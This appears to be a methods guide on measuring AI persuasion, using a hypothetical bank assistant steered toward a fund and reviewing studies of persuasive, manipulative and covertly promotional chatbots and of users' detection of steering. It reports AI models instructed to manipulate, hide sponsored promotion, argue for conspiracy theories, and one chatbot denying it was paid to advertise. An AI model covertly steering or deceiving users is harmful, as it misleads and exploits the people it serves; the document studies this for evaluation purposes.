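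A neutral assistant is the best control for measuring steering, provided that the two versions differ only in their goal. The most likely problem is a difference in length. In the expert-persuader study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to nothing. If the bank's steered version writes twice as much as the neutral one, some of the 6 points may come from the extra text.

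Some studies include human persuaders for comparison. Relative to an unrelated chat, ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3, and the same debaters after coaching by 9.7. The AI models averaged 13.9 points in the two experiments that included the debaters.

Chen and colleagues used campaign adverts for the same purpose. On whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay, an advert raised support by 13.5 percentage points over the placebo, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Their comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advert. The researchers instead used an estimate from an earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. Reweighting lowered the advert's estimated effect from 9.7 to 5.9 points,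 compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Even the immigration result compares a video of a minute or less with a conversation of about seven turns, so time and attention may explain some of the gap.

### Points, crossings and firmness

An average on a 0 to 100 scale uses all the information in the ratings but is hard to picture, so many studies also count how many people change sides. In the expert-persuader study, 48% of initial opponents who talked to an AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

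Counting the users who cross the midpoint can make a small change look large, since the count includes a user who goes from 49 to 51 but not one who goes from 5 to 45. The count also depends on where people start. If the bank's ratings follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 20, the 6-point effect raises the share of users above the midpoint by about 12 percentage points. If customers disliked the fund and started around 25, the same effect would raise it by only about 7 points.

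Chen and colleagues measured opinions on a five-point scale and reduced them to yes or no, counting indifference as no. In their second survey, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of participants on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. The models ranked in much the same order on both issues, but the survey covered only two. The instructions mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 shifted 20.4% of participants when told simply to persuade and 11.0% when told to rely on information. In the *Levers* study, by contrast, the same information instructions had made models 27% more persuasive than simple instructions. An evaluator who tries only one set of instructions may seriously underrate a model.

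Neither an average nor a crossing measures how firmly people hold their new view. Evaluators can ask users how sure they are, or present a counterargument and check whether the new view lasts. Costello and colleagues used a counterargument in their debriefing. They told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, then had them talk to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and to 10 after the second. The new beliefs were evidently not firm. However, the test made correction easy, because the rebuttal came at once and addressed each false claim, which seldom happens in ordinary life.

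### Actions

Conviction includes willingness to act, and ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate site. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition, but only by about 8 pence.

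The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With so few points to compare, these correlations are very imprecise, and the one for the eight strategies is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. A more informative result is that giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinion but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, against 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

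The petition study also suggests a reason, which is that changing people's minds seems to be a different task from getting people who already agree to act. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the cause beforehand, while extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A further check indicated that this was not simply because supporters' ratings were already near the top of the scale. If the bank only collected ratings, it could entirely miss the influence on customers who already agree. A customer who rates the fund at 85 before the conversation may still rate it at 85 afterwards but have moved her savings into it.

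The donation task in the expert-persuader study is a stricter test because participants gave real money and the AI was compared with professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity, Save the Children. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more of their £1 bonus than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, and the canvassers normally work face to face.

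Behavioural tasks, such as signing a petition, usually have no baseline because each person can do them only once. Evaluators therefore have to rely entirely on comparison with the control arm, although they can make that comparison more precise by asking people beforehand how willing they are to act.

### What remains later

In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the expert-persuader study, after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much they gave.

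These percentages compare the same people at both times, which is essential because only some participants answer a follow-up. If the persuadable ones drop out, comparing everyone's first result with the second result of those who returned would exaggerate how much the effect fades. The 12.9 points are the immediate effect among people who returned.

How much the fading matters depends on when people act. If about 40% of the bank's effect remained after a month, it would be down to 2.4 points, and a customer who decided then would be mostly free of the assistant's influence. But a customer who invests on the evening of the conversation may keep the fund for twenty years, even after she forgets why she chose it. The evaluators should therefore offer the behavioural task when customers would normally decide.

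### Why ratings of persuasiveness are weaker evidence

A cheaper method is to show people a conversation and ask how convincing it is. This measures their opinion of the text, but people can admire an argument without accepting it, or rate it highly because they already agreed with it.

*DeliberationBench* found no overall difference in how the six models it tested changed people's beliefs, but participants rated the models differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities. Because the models' effects on beliefs hardly differed, there was little for the ratings to predict. Still, an evaluator who relied on the ratings would have reported a clear ranking of the models' persuasiveness, which the measured changes in belief did not support.

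People's reports about themselves have similar limits. In the petition study, the more people felt they had learned from a version of the AI, the more it tended to change their opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The same reports did not predict signatures at all. Ratings do sometimes agree with behavior. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, and they gave it more money. The researchers note that such uniformly high ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced, in which case they don't show what convinced people.

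### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues measured most of these outcomes together in a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in the other gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

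The researchers divided belief change into two kinds. In a *flip*, a participant started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and ended on the model's side. In *strengthening*, a participant who started on the model's side, or exactly at 50, moved further in its direction. Participants then had chances to act, for example by signing a petition, asking to see a financial adviser or staking a bonus on the investment they had chosen. The petitions, charities and products were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

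The results are *odds ratios*. If 20% of people flip after reading the cards and 30% after the conversation, the odds are 20 to 80 and 30 to 70, or 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means that the conversation did no better than the cards, though it may still have influenced people. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective, which may partly explain the model's poor result there.

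The researchers had another model search the model's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Despite this difference, the instructions had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or actions on policy. In finance they led to more strengthening but not significantly more flips, and in health they led to more flips.

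Individual tactics were weakly and inconsistently related to success. Participants were less likely to end up on the model's side after conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, while attacks on other groups of people were associated with slightly more belief change. The study didn't assign tactics at random, so these correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because a user is already resisting. The study does establish that evaluators need to count tactics and measure effects separately, because neither measure can substitute for the other.

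Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On health and policy, people in India were more likely to act even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These tests combined the conditions and compared how often each outcome occurred in each country, so they did not measure how much the conversation added beyond the cards. People in India may have been more willing to sign and donate regardless of what they had read. To learn whether its assistant has more influence in one country than in another, the bank would need to include a control arm in each and compare the effects.

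### Whether the change was warranted

The bank would measure the same 6 points whether the assistant had explained the fund's low fees or made them up. A change of mind is *warranted* when the person has good reasons for it, and none of the outcomes above measures whether the person has them.

Checking facts is an obvious first step, especially since a model can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate. In the *Levers* study, instructing a version of GPT-4o to use information made it more persuasive but reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that this does not mean falsehoods persuade better than facts. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of reliable ones. Participants in the expert-persuader study were poor at spotting inaccuracy, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost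 unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate.

*DeliberationBench* tests whether conversations with a model change people's opinions in the same direction as a fair process, the *deliberative poll*. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American polls, covering 65 proposals, and had 4,088 new participants either discuss the same subjects with a model or chat about travel. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among participants who discussed the subjects with a model. The travel group showed no such pattern.

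The resemblance was limited, because deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans and talking to a model did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter users' existing views more than a stranger from the other party would, but they did not test this. They also accept that a poll is an imperfect standard, since someone has to select the briefings, the facts may change afterwards, and a model could sometimes improve on the poll's conclusion. These models had no goal to pursue, so the result may not hold for models that do.

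The conspiracy experiments show most clearly that the average size of an effect cannot distinguish a model that misleads people from one that informs them. A fact-check classified as false 91% of the theories that participants named. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief rose by 11.9 points, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.9 points. The difference in size was not significant. Other measures did distinguish the two conditions to some degree. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the other group. In the last experiment, debunking had a much larger effect than arguing for a theory on what people were willing to post.

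Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, partly because the model now sometimes declined to promote the theory. Debunking stayed about as effective as before. But belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points in the conversations where the standard model's claims were most accurate. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context, so a bank that checks every sentence of a sales pitch for errors could still miss that the pitch is misleading.

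The bank can run a more direct check, because the fund suits some customers better than others. Independent advisers could judge beforehand, from each user's age, savings and plans, whether the fund is a sensible choice for them. Suppose it suits half of the users, and steering raises ratings by 3 points in that half and by 9 points in the other. The average effect is still 6 points, but three-quarters of it comes from users the fund doesn't suit.

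## Measuring whether users notice they are being guided

The 6-point effect on customers' ratings does not show whether they knew the assistant was promoting the fund. To find out, the bank's evaluators can ask every user afterwards whether the assistant tried to guide them towards a particular choice. Suppose 132 of the 600 users of the steering version answer yes. That 22% is the share of users who reported being guided, which may differ from the share who noticed the steering.

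But 72 of the 600 users of the neutral version also answer yes. Some of these false alarms may come from people who expect every bank to push its own products, and others from people who mistook ordinary advice for a sales pitch. The steered group includes similar people, so some of the 132 would have answered yes whatever the assistant wrote.

### Sensitivity and willingness to answer yes

*Signal detection theory* separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they answer yes. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, where an operator who reports every flicker never misses a plane but is of little use. The calculation starts from two rates:

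- The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of steered users who report guidance: 132 ÷ 600 = 0.22.
- The *false alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of neutral users who report it: 72 ÷ 600 = 0.12.

The theory assumes that every conversation leaves the user with some degree of suspicion. Across users, suspicion follows a bell curve after neutral conversations and a curve of the same shape after steered ones, with a higher average if users pick up any sign of the steering. Users answer yes when their suspicion exceeds a cut-off.

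*Sensitivity*, or *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the centres. Evaluators cannot observe suspicion directly, but they can calculate both numbers from *H* and *F*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. Half the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, *z*(0.16) is about −1.

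For the bank, *z*(0.22) is about −0.77 and *z*(0.12) about −1.17. Sensitivity is therefore −0.77 + 1.17 = 0.40, and the criterion is −½ × (−0.77 − 1.17) = 0.97.

A *d*′ of 0 means users cannot tell the two versions apart. At 0.40, the two curves still overlap heavily. If someone with this sensitivity compared a steered conversation with a neutral one and picked the more suspicious, they would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

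A criterion of 0 would put the cut-off halfway between the curves. The bank's users have theirs almost one standard deviation higher, so they are very reluctant to report guidance. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, about 58% of steered users and 42% of neutral users would have answered yes, so the hit rate of 22% is low partly because of this reluctance.

The following invented results show how the numbers move.

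| Result | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's test | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| The same test after a warning about steering | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Users who suspect most assistants but cannot tell them apart | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Users who notice most steering | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

The warning more than doubles the hit rate by making users more willing to answer yes, without making them better at telling the versions apart.

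In research on fake images, too, counting only the fakes people catch can give a misleading picture of training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5. The paper's own 30-minute course for 32 American intelligence analysts raised overall accuracy by 9 points, mainly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. A count of caught fakes alone would have overrated the earlier training and missed most of the benefit of the analysts' course.

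The probability that a report is correct depends on how common steering is, as well as on the two rates. In the bank's test, half of the users have the steering version, and 132 of the 204 reports (65%) are correct. If only one conversation in 20 involved steering and the two rates stayed the same, about 9% of reports would be correct.

### Rates of 0 or 1

If nobody or everybody in a group answers yes, *z* is infinite and *d*′ has no usable value. This happens mostly in small pilots. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of users in each group.

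Suppose that 5 of 20 steered users and none of 20 neutral users answer yes. The corrected rates are 5.5 ÷ 21 = 0.26 and 0.5 ÷ 21 = 0.02, which give a *d*′ of about 1.34. Another correction replaces only the zero rate, using 1 ÷ (2 × 20) = 0.025, and gives about 1.29. Evaluators should choose a correction before they see the data and report which one they used. The size of the pilot matters more than this choice, because if just one neutral user had answered yes, the first correction would give 0.83 instead of 1.34.

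### What one answer per person can show

Each of the bank's users answers once, so *d*′ describes the group, not any individual. A value of 0.40 could mean that every steered user had a faint sense of being pushed, or that about 11% of them clearly noticed the steering while the rest answered yes as often as the neutral users did. Questioning the same people again cannot settle this, because being asked once can affect their later answers.

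Studies of whether people can tell AI from humans don't measure whether users notice being guided, but some of them collect several answers per person. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on tasks in groups of three by text chat, and nobody told them that some teammates were AI. Each participant then judged whether each of their two teammates was AI. They identified 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as AI, which gives a *d*′ of 0.117, too small to distinguish from zero.

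The researchers also calculated *d*′ for individuals and concluded that the average did not hide a minority of good detectors. But each person made only two judgments, so an individual's score can take only a few values, and a handful of good detectors would be hard to tell from lucky guessers.

Evaluators can also ask people to choose between two answers. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers, one from a human and one from a GPT model. Suspecting every answer doesn't help in this design, because each pair contains exactly one AI answer. The wording of the task still affected the results. With answers from GPT-5, *d*′ was 0.77 when people had to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when they had to find the human's.

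The bank could show new users pairs of conversations, one steered and one neutral, and ask which assistant was pushing a fund. This would measure what people notice when they know that one of the assistants is pushing a fund. Customers thinking about their savings would probably notice less.

### The shopping experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the closest published test to the bank's case. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and people choosing without any influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

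The experiment had five arms. In one, people used a search page that listed sponsored books first. In another, a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. In the other three, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot also had instructions to hide the promotion. Each chat used one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between models within any arm.

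Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes then marked the books they thought the system had favoured. All participants also chose twice whether to swap their book for one dollar, once before and once after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Named books that were sponsored, among those reporting bias | Detection score | Kept the book, before and after debriefing |
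|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 33.1%, 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 30.3%, 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 37.6%, 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 38.8%, 33.8% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 38.2%, 33.0% |

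Compared with the search page, persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and even the hidden version nearly doubled it. The researchers ran the first three arms in January 2026 and the last two in February, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two sets, though people recruited from the same panel two weeks apart are probably similar.

Salvi and colleagues conclude from the detection scores that the vast majority of participants did not detect the promotion, but this conclusion depends on how they built the score.

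### Problems with the detection score

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scores zero, so the average score is roughly the share of participants who reported bias multiplied by their accuracy. For the chat with open persuasion, 22.3% × 80.1% gives the 17.9% in the table.

Some participants who scored zero noticed nothing. Others may have noticed that the chatbot favored one book but taken this for enthusiasm, or may not have wanted to accuse it of bias on thin evidence. In signal detection terms, a strict criterion for reporting bias lowers the score just as poor sensitivity does, so the score cannot distinguish the two.

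Results from the arm with labels suggest that this problem is serious. Participants had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" next to them, yet about 60% reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, but Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed them without connecting them with bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, some participants scored zero even though they knew which books were sponsored.

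Guessing can also raise the score. Someone who reports bias and marks one book at random will be right 20% of the time. If the 11.7% who reported bias on the search page had all guessed this way, the average score would have been 2.3%, close to the actual 2.9%.

The larger gap is that every arm included promotion, so the experiment has no false alarm rate. The nearest substitute is the 10.7% of people who reported bias when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. Some of those reports may have been correct, because the order did favour the sponsored books. Using 10.7% as *F* gives a *d*′ of about 0.48 for open persuasion, 0.99 for persuasion with labels and 0.19 for hidden persuasion. These figures measure how well people distinguished active persuasion from favourable placement. People might be better at distinguishing persuasion from no promotion at all.

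Participants exposed to hidden persuasion were not significantly more likely to report bias than those exposed to placement alone. But those who did report bias named sponsored books 68.0% of the time, compared with 37.6% for placement. A few participants had evidently noticed real bias, so it is worth also asking users what the system promoted, since yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown this.

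A sixth arm would have fixed most of this. The software could mark a fifth of the books as before, but the chatbot would present them exactly like the rest. The share of people who reported bias would then be the false alarm rate, and the books they picked as favoured would show how often guesses match the marked ones by chance.

The choice between the book and the dollar gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the word "bias". Before debriefing, the share who kept their book did not differ significantly between arms. After debriefing, it fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three arms with persuasion, by 3.2 points in the chat with placement only, and by 1.2 points on the search page, where the change was not significant. In the arm with open persuasion, 26 people, about one in six of those who had kept the book, switched to the dollar, and 5 switched from the dollar to the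 book.

The drop after the debriefing was 5.0 points in the arm with labels, almost the same as in the arms without them. It should have been smaller if people had already learned everything important from the labels, so Salvi and colleagues infer that the debriefing was more informative than the labels. But the debriefing also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and some people may have reacted to that description instead of learning anything new about their book.

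Despite these problems, the experiment shows that most people did not report bias when asked directly, even in an arm where 61.2% chose a sponsored book. It is weaker evidence that few people noticed the promotion.

### Noticing a product and noticing a push

An earlier study of advertising helps explain why people might see a promotion and not report it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. They gave 179 people a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. The models were GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Participants did everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters, and each conversation contained about eight promotions on average.

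Across the versions with adverts, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant had seen Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned but thought the chatbot had chosen them because they were popular and trustworthy. This is a reasonable guess, since a chatbot without adverts might well recommend both.

The paper's introduction also states that 49.15% of participants did not notice any adverts even with a disclosure. In the detailed results, about the same share did not notice the small "Sponsored" link below the answers. Someone could easily overlook the link and still spot the advert, so the figure is not a miss rate for advertising. To calculate *d*′, an evaluator would need the share of participants who reported advertising in the versions with adverts and in the version without them.

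The bank should therefore ask customers whether the assistant was guiding them towards the fund, not whether they remember its name.

### Choosing the words

Small changes in a question's wording can produce very different answers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them about a policy. Participants then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average, they rated the statement that their partner was trying to influence their opinion 4.87, that it had tried to manipulate them 2.80, and that they felt deceived 1.85.

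About a third of these people had read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, which raised some of the averages, but the same people answered all three questions about the same conversation. An evaluator who asked only about manipulation might conclude that hardly anyone noticed the persuasion. When a question uses a word such as "manipulate", "deceive" or perhaps "bias", people have to judge whether the influence was fair as well as whether it happened. The bank should include one question about whether the assistant tried to guide the user towards a particular choice, and a separate question about whether the user minded.

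A direct question can also prompt people to report things that never happened. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI, a second group the same label and a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive goal, and a control group neither. At the end, 97.8% of the label-only group remembered the label, but 150 of the 509 people in the control group (29.5%) also reported seeing one.

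They were probably not answering carelessly. About 98% of the control group knew they had been talking to an AI, and they may have assumed that a label had told them so. Similarly, a customer of the bank who believes that banks push their own funds may infer, when asked, that this assistant did too.

Only 1.4% of the people who had seen just the AI label falsely remembered a disclosure of persuasive intent. Of those who had really seen one, 79.1% remembered it. Judged by hits alone, people remembered the AI label better. Once false alarms are included, *d*′ is about 2.5 for the label and 3.0 for the intent disclosure, so memory of the intent disclosure was in fact more accurate. (Whether such disclosures also weaken persuasion is a separate question.)

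### Choosing the order and timing

Open questions should come before direct ones, because a direct question reveals what the researchers are looking for. Tang and colleagues did not mention advertising until participants had used the chatbot, rated its answers and described its influence in their own words. They then asked whether it had been advertising or trying to manipulate them. They report that participants mostly began to see the adverts negatively once the questions turned to products and advertising, so answers from that point on partly reflect the questionnaire.

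The bank's evaluators could use this order:

1. Users rate the fund again and decide whether to invest the bonus, so that no question about steering can affect the main results.
2. They describe the assistant's advice in their own words. Coders who don't know which version each person used count the answers that mention a push.
3. They answer whether the assistant tried to guide them towards a particular choice, and how sure they are.
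4. Those who answer yes name the option and explain what made them think so.
5. The evaluators debrief them.

The open question will miss people who noticed a push but didn't think it worth mentioning. The direct question will catch more of them but also produce more false alarms. Evaluators should calculate and report *H* and *F* separately for each question. The fourth step also needs the control arm, since users in that arm who wrongly suspect a push will often name the bank's own fund.

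Asking users during the chat whether they think they are being steered would catch suspicions that they later forget. It would also make them suspicious of every later message, which could change both their choice and their final answer about steering. If timing matters, the evaluators can interrupt only a separate, randomly chosen group.

Transcripts let researchers study a conversation without interrupting it. In the study by Tang and colleagues, roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising unprompted, and others asked it to remove the product mentions. Such remarks are good evidence that a person noticed something at that moment, but counting them will understate detection because many people who become suspicious say nothing. The chatbot's reply may also remove the suspicion. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it answered no.

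### Handling "not sure"

When people have to answer yes or no, some who are unsure will guess. Offering "not sure" avoids this, but evaluators then have to decide how to count those answers. In the study by Yan and colleagues, participants chose "not sure" in 16.4% of judgments, and the published hit and false alarm rates count these as not reporting AI. Leaving them out would raise the hit rate from 31.7% to 37.7% and the false alarm rate from 27.6% to 33.1%, but *d*′ would hardly change, because people were about equally unsure about AI and human teammates.

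The way evaluators count "not sure" answers could matter more at the bank. If steered users often have a vague feeling that something is off, many of them will choose "not sure", and counting those answers as "no" would hide a real difference between the groups. Evaluators should report how many people in each group chose "not sure" and show the result with both ways of counting.

A scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" keeps more information than a yes-or-no answer. Evaluators don't have to choose a single cut-off for a yes, because each point on the scale can serve as one and gives its own pair of *H* and *F*. Plotting these pairs, with *H* against *F*, produces a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen steered user is more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. An area of 0.5 means users can't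 tell the versions apart, and a *d*′ of 0.40 corresponds to an area of about 0.61.

### Whether there was anything to notice

A low *d*′ can mean that the steering left no visible trace in the conversation or that users missed the trace. Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities for AI-written text by training a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People did far worse on the same answers, so most of them were overlooking available information.

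The shopping experiment contained visible signs of this kind. When the chatbot persuaded openly, its descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than those of the other books, and it added caveats and warnings to the other books far more often. When it was told to hide the promotion, the difference in length shrank to 29 words. A shopper could in principle have spotted the favoured book by comparing description lengths.

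The bank can run a similar check by training a program to tell steered transcripts from neutral ones and testing it on conversations with other users. If the program detects steering that users miss, the evaluators can find which features it relies on and test whether pointing them out raises users' *d*′. If the program fails too, the steering may still leave traces that the program was not built to measure. A single conversation may also contain no sign of steering, for instance when the assistant recommends its favoured fund and a neutral assistant would have given that customer the same advice.

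## Measuring whether a model keeps its assigned register

The bank requires both versions of its assistant to write in a plain, neutral register. Readers will disagree about what "plain" and "neutral" mean, so the evaluators need a more exact target. They can build one from human writing, then measure how far the assistant's replies are from it and whether the distance grows during a conversation.

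### Building the target

The evaluators first collect texts that people wrote in the register, for the same purpose and in the same medium as the assistant's replies. The bank could use several hundred written chats in which its advisers answered customers' questions about funds. Readers who didn't help write the assistant's instructions should select the texts. Newspaper articles about funds would be a poor target, even if plainly written, because a journalist isn't answering a customer.

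*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models with human writing in five registers. It used only human texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, since later texts may contain AI writing.

The evaluators then hold back part of the sample and use the rest as the reference sample. As with users, they should split the sample by adviser, so that nobody's habits appear in both parts. They measure how much the assistant's replies differ from the reference sample, and do the same for the held-back chats. Advisers don't all write alike, so the held-back chats will differ from it too, and the size of that difference shows how much of the assistant's difference is ordinary human variation.

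### Style, tone and content

A writer's personal style is the set of habits she keeps from one situation to the next, such as a fondness for dashes. A register is what different writers have in common when they do the same job. Tone is the attitude a text conveys, so two letters can be equally formal while one is friendly and the other cold. When the bank asks for "neutral", it is partly asking for a certain tone, so the evaluators should score neutrality separately from plainness.

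Content is the hardest of these to keep out of a register score. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 400 ordinary writers and trained programs to identify who had written a text. In one test, four models wrote from a summary of a news article, with no example of the journalist's writing to imitate. The right journalist was still among the programs' top five candidates 84–88% of the time, compared with 10% for five random picks from the 50 names. Wang and colleagues think this is because journalists cover different subjects. The bank's human chats and its test conversations should therefore cover the same topics in similar proportions.

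### Counting features of language

The oldest of the instruments counts grammatical features. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 that vary between registers, including past-tense verbs and nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "investment" from "invest"). The calculation has four steps:

1. Software labels the grammar of each text and counts the features.
2. It divides the counts by the length of the text.
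3. It subtracts the human average for each feature and divides by the standard deviation, so that rare and common features carry similar weight.
4. It adds up features that tend to occur together, which gives the text a position on six *dimensions*.

One dimension runs from involved language, as in a chat between friends, to informational language, as in an encyclopedia. Others cover storytelling, open persuasion, abstractness, how explicitly a text identifies what it refers to, and signs that the writer improvised.

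Nieth and colleagues found that all seven models used longer words than people did in every register, and nearly always used more nominalisations. A team that sees this in its own results can ask for shorter words and more verbs.

This method is less reliable on short texts. Nieth and colleagues cut their texts to about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the counts are stable only at roughly that length or above. Many chat replies are much shorter, and a single past-tense verb can noticeably change the profile of a 60-word reply. The bank can join replies from the same turn of several conversations until they reach 400 tokens, although this hides differences between individual replies.

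Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used dimensions of this kind to test 16 models in English and Czech. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text, asked it to continue, and compared the result with what the human had written next. For each dimension they calculated:

score = average difference between model and human ÷ standard error of the shift between the human text's own two parts

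The divisor accounts for the fact that people also change register as they write. In the English sample, the second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts.

In English, the base version of Llama 3.1, which had no training in following instructions, did best. Its overall shift was comparable to the shift between the two parts of the human texts. In Czech, Claude 3 Opus did best, but its overall score of nearly 40 was about as bad as those of the worst models in English.

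These scores probably exaggerate how far the models were from human writing. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same model would score worse on a larger collection, and a score of 40 does not mean 40 times the normal human variation. The Czech and English totals are also not directly comparable, because the Czech total combines eight dimensions and the English total six. Czech was still clearly harder, since some models could not produce usable Czech at all. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but a bank with customers in several languages should still test each language.

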